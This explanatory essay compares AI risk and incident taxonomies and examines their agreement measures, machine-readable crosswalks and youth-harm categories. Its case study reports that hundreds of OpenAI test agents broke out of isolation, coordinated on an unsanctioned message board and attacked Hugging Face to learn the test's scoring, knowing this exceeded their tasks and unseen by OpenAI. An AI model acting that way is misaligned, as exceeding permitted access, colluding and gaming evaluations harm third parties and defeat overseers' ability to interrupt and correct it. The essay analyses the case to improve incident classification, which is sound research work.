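Suppose a travel chatbot invents a reopening date for a road the council has closed because of flooding. It sends 30 drivers down the road, and one drives into deep water and breaks an arm.

The second case is a real one from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on an outside team's several days at OpenAI, reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

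The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and warn that the agents were often unreliable. The totals are therefore approximate. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking the platform, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Framework | The flooded road | The break-in |
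|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM | Truthfulness | Machine ethics, at a stretch |
| Fan | No place | No place |
| Da | Reliability | No place |
| NIST profile | Confabulation, and human-AI configuration if drivers trusted the chatbot too readily | Information security, in part |
| MIT domains | Misinformation | AI system safety |
| AutoTrust | Trustfulness, although its questions concern pictures of roads | No place |

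The codes for the flooded road describe the false answer or the drivers' trust in it, but none of them records the broken arm. The codes also depend on what caused the false answer. If a prankster had planted a false report in the council's data, the case would move from reliability to security in Da's list, and from trustfulness to safety in AutoTrust. Fan's survey has no category for the original case but would put this one under security. The drivers would have received the same wrong directions either way, and the agency might not learn the cause for weeks.

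The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit any category in Fan, Da or AutoTrust, because their security and safety categories treat the model as the target of an attack, and in this case the models were the attackers. NIST's information security risk includes AI that makes cyberattacks easier, but it mainly concerns people who use AI to carry out those attacks.

TrustLLM tests machine ethics partly by having models choose suitable actions in moral scenarios. But a model that chooses well in a test can still choose badly in practice. The agents at OpenAI recognised that they were exceeding their tasks, so testing for that recognition would have missed the problem.

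The MIT repository covers the case best, since its safety domain includes AI systems that pursue their own goals and systems that interact with each other. Its causal taxonomy fits less well. The entity is an AI and the act was intentional, but the timing is hard to classify. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so "before deployment" is the natural code, even though the victim was a real company outside the laboratory.

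Some newer lists have categories that suit agents better. TrustGen added a dimension for advanced AI risk, and Pu and colleagues have a separate group for human control, which requires practical ways to inspect, interrupt and correct a system. The break-in fits that group well, because OpenAI didn't know about the attack and so couldn't interrupt it.

### How consistently people sort risks

Researchers test a taxonomy by asking several people to sort the same items independently. One measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which Rafe and Das also used for their judge models. If *Dₒ* is the observed disagreement and *Dₑ* the disagreement expected by chance, it is

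α = 1 − *Dₒ* / *Dₑ*

If two people disagree on 8% of incidents and would disagree on 30% by chance, alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.30, or about 0.73. By convention, values above 0.80 support firm conclusions and values from 0.67 to 0.80 support tentative ones.

Agreement varies a lot. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), two people sorted summaries of AI's impacts reported in the news into AIR 2024's 16 level-2 categories, with an alpha of 0.97. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 incidents involving children and tested agreement on 150 of them. Alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure that led to it. For a yes-or-no judgement about plausible worst cases, Cohen's kappa, a similar measure, was 0.58.

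People seem to agree more easily on what happened than on why. Coders in the child safety study disagreed most when they had to distinguish improper use from malicious use, or a breach of social norms from a breach of governance rules. If a pupil makes a fake picture of a classmate and calls it a joke, the coder has to guess the pupil's intention from a short news report. MIT's domain codes may therefore be more reliable than its intent codes.

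People's training and background also affect how they classify incidents. In a trial for *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people classified five AI security incidents, and agreement ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. They disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less experience than the third. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that better definitions and examples reduced differences between annotators but could not remove them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experience.

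Low agreement can still be useful. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) used alpha to find contentious definitions and gaps in its list.

Software can make classifications more consistent without making them more accurate. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a language model to classify each incident three times and kept every category that appeared at least twice. If the model assigns a category with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the category is kept with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A wrong category that the model picks 90% of the time would be kept in 97% of cases.

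All these studies measure agreement within a single list. A crosswalk requires people to interpret two lists and then decide whether their categories match, which leaves more room for disagreement.

### IBM's machine-readable links

Bagehorn and colleagues designed IBM's AI Risk Atlas so that organisations would not have to build every mapping between risk taxonomies themselves. It is meant to help, for example, a company that has already classified its systems under one taxonomy and wants to adopt another.

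The Atlas groups risks by where they arise: in the input, during inference (when the model is running), in the output, or outside the technology. A staff list in the training data would be an input risk, while a chatbot that reveals a driver's address would be an output risk. Each entry describes a risk, explains why it matters, gives a public example if there is one, and lists related risks from other taxonomies.

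Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools, stores these links in a form that software can read. It covers NIST's framework, the MIT repository, AIR 2024 and a list of ten risks from the software security organisation OWASP. The links use a standard mapping format that can record whether two entries mean the same thing or one is broader than the other.

If the transit agency has labelled a problem "confabulation", the software can follow the link to "hallucination" in the Atlas, and from there to actions NIST suggests or to programs that detect some kinds of bad output. A language model can also suggest which risks apply to a planned use and help fill in compliance questionnaires, with people checking the results. Organisations can add their own risks and links.

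The links are still human judgements. The Atlas connects hallucination to NIST's confabulation, which is nearly the same thing, but also to OWASP's "overreliance", which describes users relying on a false answer. An agency that treated all three terms as equivalent might test its chatbot for invented bus times and wrongly record that it had also tested whether passengers check them.

Errors can build up when software follows several links. If each link is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of three is right 73% of the time (0.9³). People should therefore check any chain that leads to an important decision.

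Even so, published links are better than private spreadsheets because outsiders can inspect and correct them. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) applies a similar idea to a single law. An ontology is a formal description of a subject's concepts and how they relate, so software could use one to connect a company's description of its system to terms in the Act. Both projects can show whether hallucination has been classified under robustness or truthfulness, but they can't settle where it belongs.

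### What a taxonomy of young people's risks added

Links between existing lists can't reveal a risk that all the lists lack. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth*, looked for such risks in three sources:

- 344 chat logs from 11 young people
- 30,305 Reddit posts and comments from September to December 2024
- 153 incidents from two public databases

Three researchers coded a fifth of each source and discussed their disagreements. They then divided the rest among themselves and met weekly to update the categories. They identified 84 specific risks in six groups: mental wellbeing, behavioural and social development, toxicity, misuse and exploitation, bias and discrimination, and privacy.

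Yu and colleagues describe the first two groups, mental wellbeing and development, as new. The first covers emotional dependence on a chatbot, difficulty telling a relationship with it from a real one, and poor responses to a young person in distress. The second covers withdrawal from friends, loss of social skills, and chatbots that encourage lying or ignore a user's boundaries. One student used to turn to an AI friend when upset and later found it hard to open up to real people.

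The claim of novelty is partly too strong, because NIST's profile already included emotional entanglement and DeepMind's first taxonomy covered users who confide in chatbots. The developmental risks look newer, because they concern skills and habits that a child hasn't formed yet. A 13-year-old who spends a month talking mainly to a chatbot may lose touch with friends, as an adult might, and may also miss practice in making them.

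The taxonomy also shows how harm can build up over many conversations. One sympathetic reply to a lonely teenager may be harmless or even helpful, but hundreds could replace contact with other people. TrustLLM and the other benchmarks in the crosswalk mostly score answers one at a time, so they would miss this cumulative harm.

General risk lists often treat children only as victims. Yu and colleagues also found young people who used AI to harm others, for example by making fake sexual images of classmates. A school might therefore need rules for pupils as well as better filters.

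The choice of sources affected the result. One theme, chatbots exploiting a young person's stage of development, appeared only in the chat logs, not in the news reports or on Reddit. But 11 people are too few to show how common any of these risks are, and some of the volunteers were young adults. Most of the data came from English-speaking communities, and Reddit users who worry about AI may be more likely to write about it.

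Jiao and colleagues instead started from general taxonomies and added types of harm that the incidents required, such as compulsive use and sexual exploitation. They kept most of the general categories and mainly changed the more detailed level. They also coded harm to the individual child separately from wider harm. In one case, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore misidentified a bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. They coded this as loss of rights for the student and erosion of due process for society.

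### One standard taxonomy or several?

Huang and colleagues argue for a common set of guidelines because companies and governments have written their own definitions of trustworthiness, which are fragmented and sometimes conflict. A shared set would give new developers and policymakers a starting point and could bring industries closer together, while each organisation could still adapt it to its own needs.

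A common taxonomy would also make it possible to combine incident counts. If one transit agency reports 40 cases of confabulation and another reports 25 failures of reliability, the total number of confabulations may not be 65, because the second figure could include late answers and system crashes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database offers several taxonomies, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

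They also give reasons to keep more than one taxonomy. Some taxonomies classify why an incident happened, while others classify the harm it caused. An engineer repairing the travel chatbot needs to know that it invented the reopening date, and an insurer needs to know that a driver broke an arm. A single list covering both causes and harms would have to be very long or use categories too vague to help either of them.

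A taxonomy's purpose matters as much as its subject. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) lists 12 political risks in four categories, including an AI arms race. Arda presents them as priorities for policymakers rather than a complete list, and notes that how people develop taxonomies depends heavily on context. The list would be useful to a foreign ministry, but a bus company would find little to act on in most of its categories.

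A fixed standard could also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy based on the AI methods of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories keeps them useful but makes it harder to compare new figures with old ones. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, shows that lists designed for models that only answer questions now need categories for what agents do.

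The case for standardising legal definitions is much stronger, because they determine who has to report what. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days in other cases. California's law also covers some deceptive behaviour by advanced models that increases catastrophic risk, even if no one has been harmed yet. A company that operates in both places must follow both definitions, so differences between them add costs and may leave some events unreported in one place.

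The best arrangement is probably a small set of shared definitions with several taxonomies based on them. The child safety study shows that this can work, since most of its general categories remained while the detailed types changed. Similarly, a hospital could divide "false output" into wrong doses and wrong diagnoses, while a transit agency could divide it into wrong times and wrong routes. Both could still report comparable totals for false output.

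Organisations should also keep a plain account of each incident alongside its codes, recording what the system did, who suffered harm and how badly, and which safeguards failed. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs across many deployments counts as one incident or many. The break-in raises a similar problem because it could count as one attack or as about 700 incidents, one for each agent that broke the rules. Later researchers could use the account to count the incident either way, and to recode it when someone writes a better category for agents.
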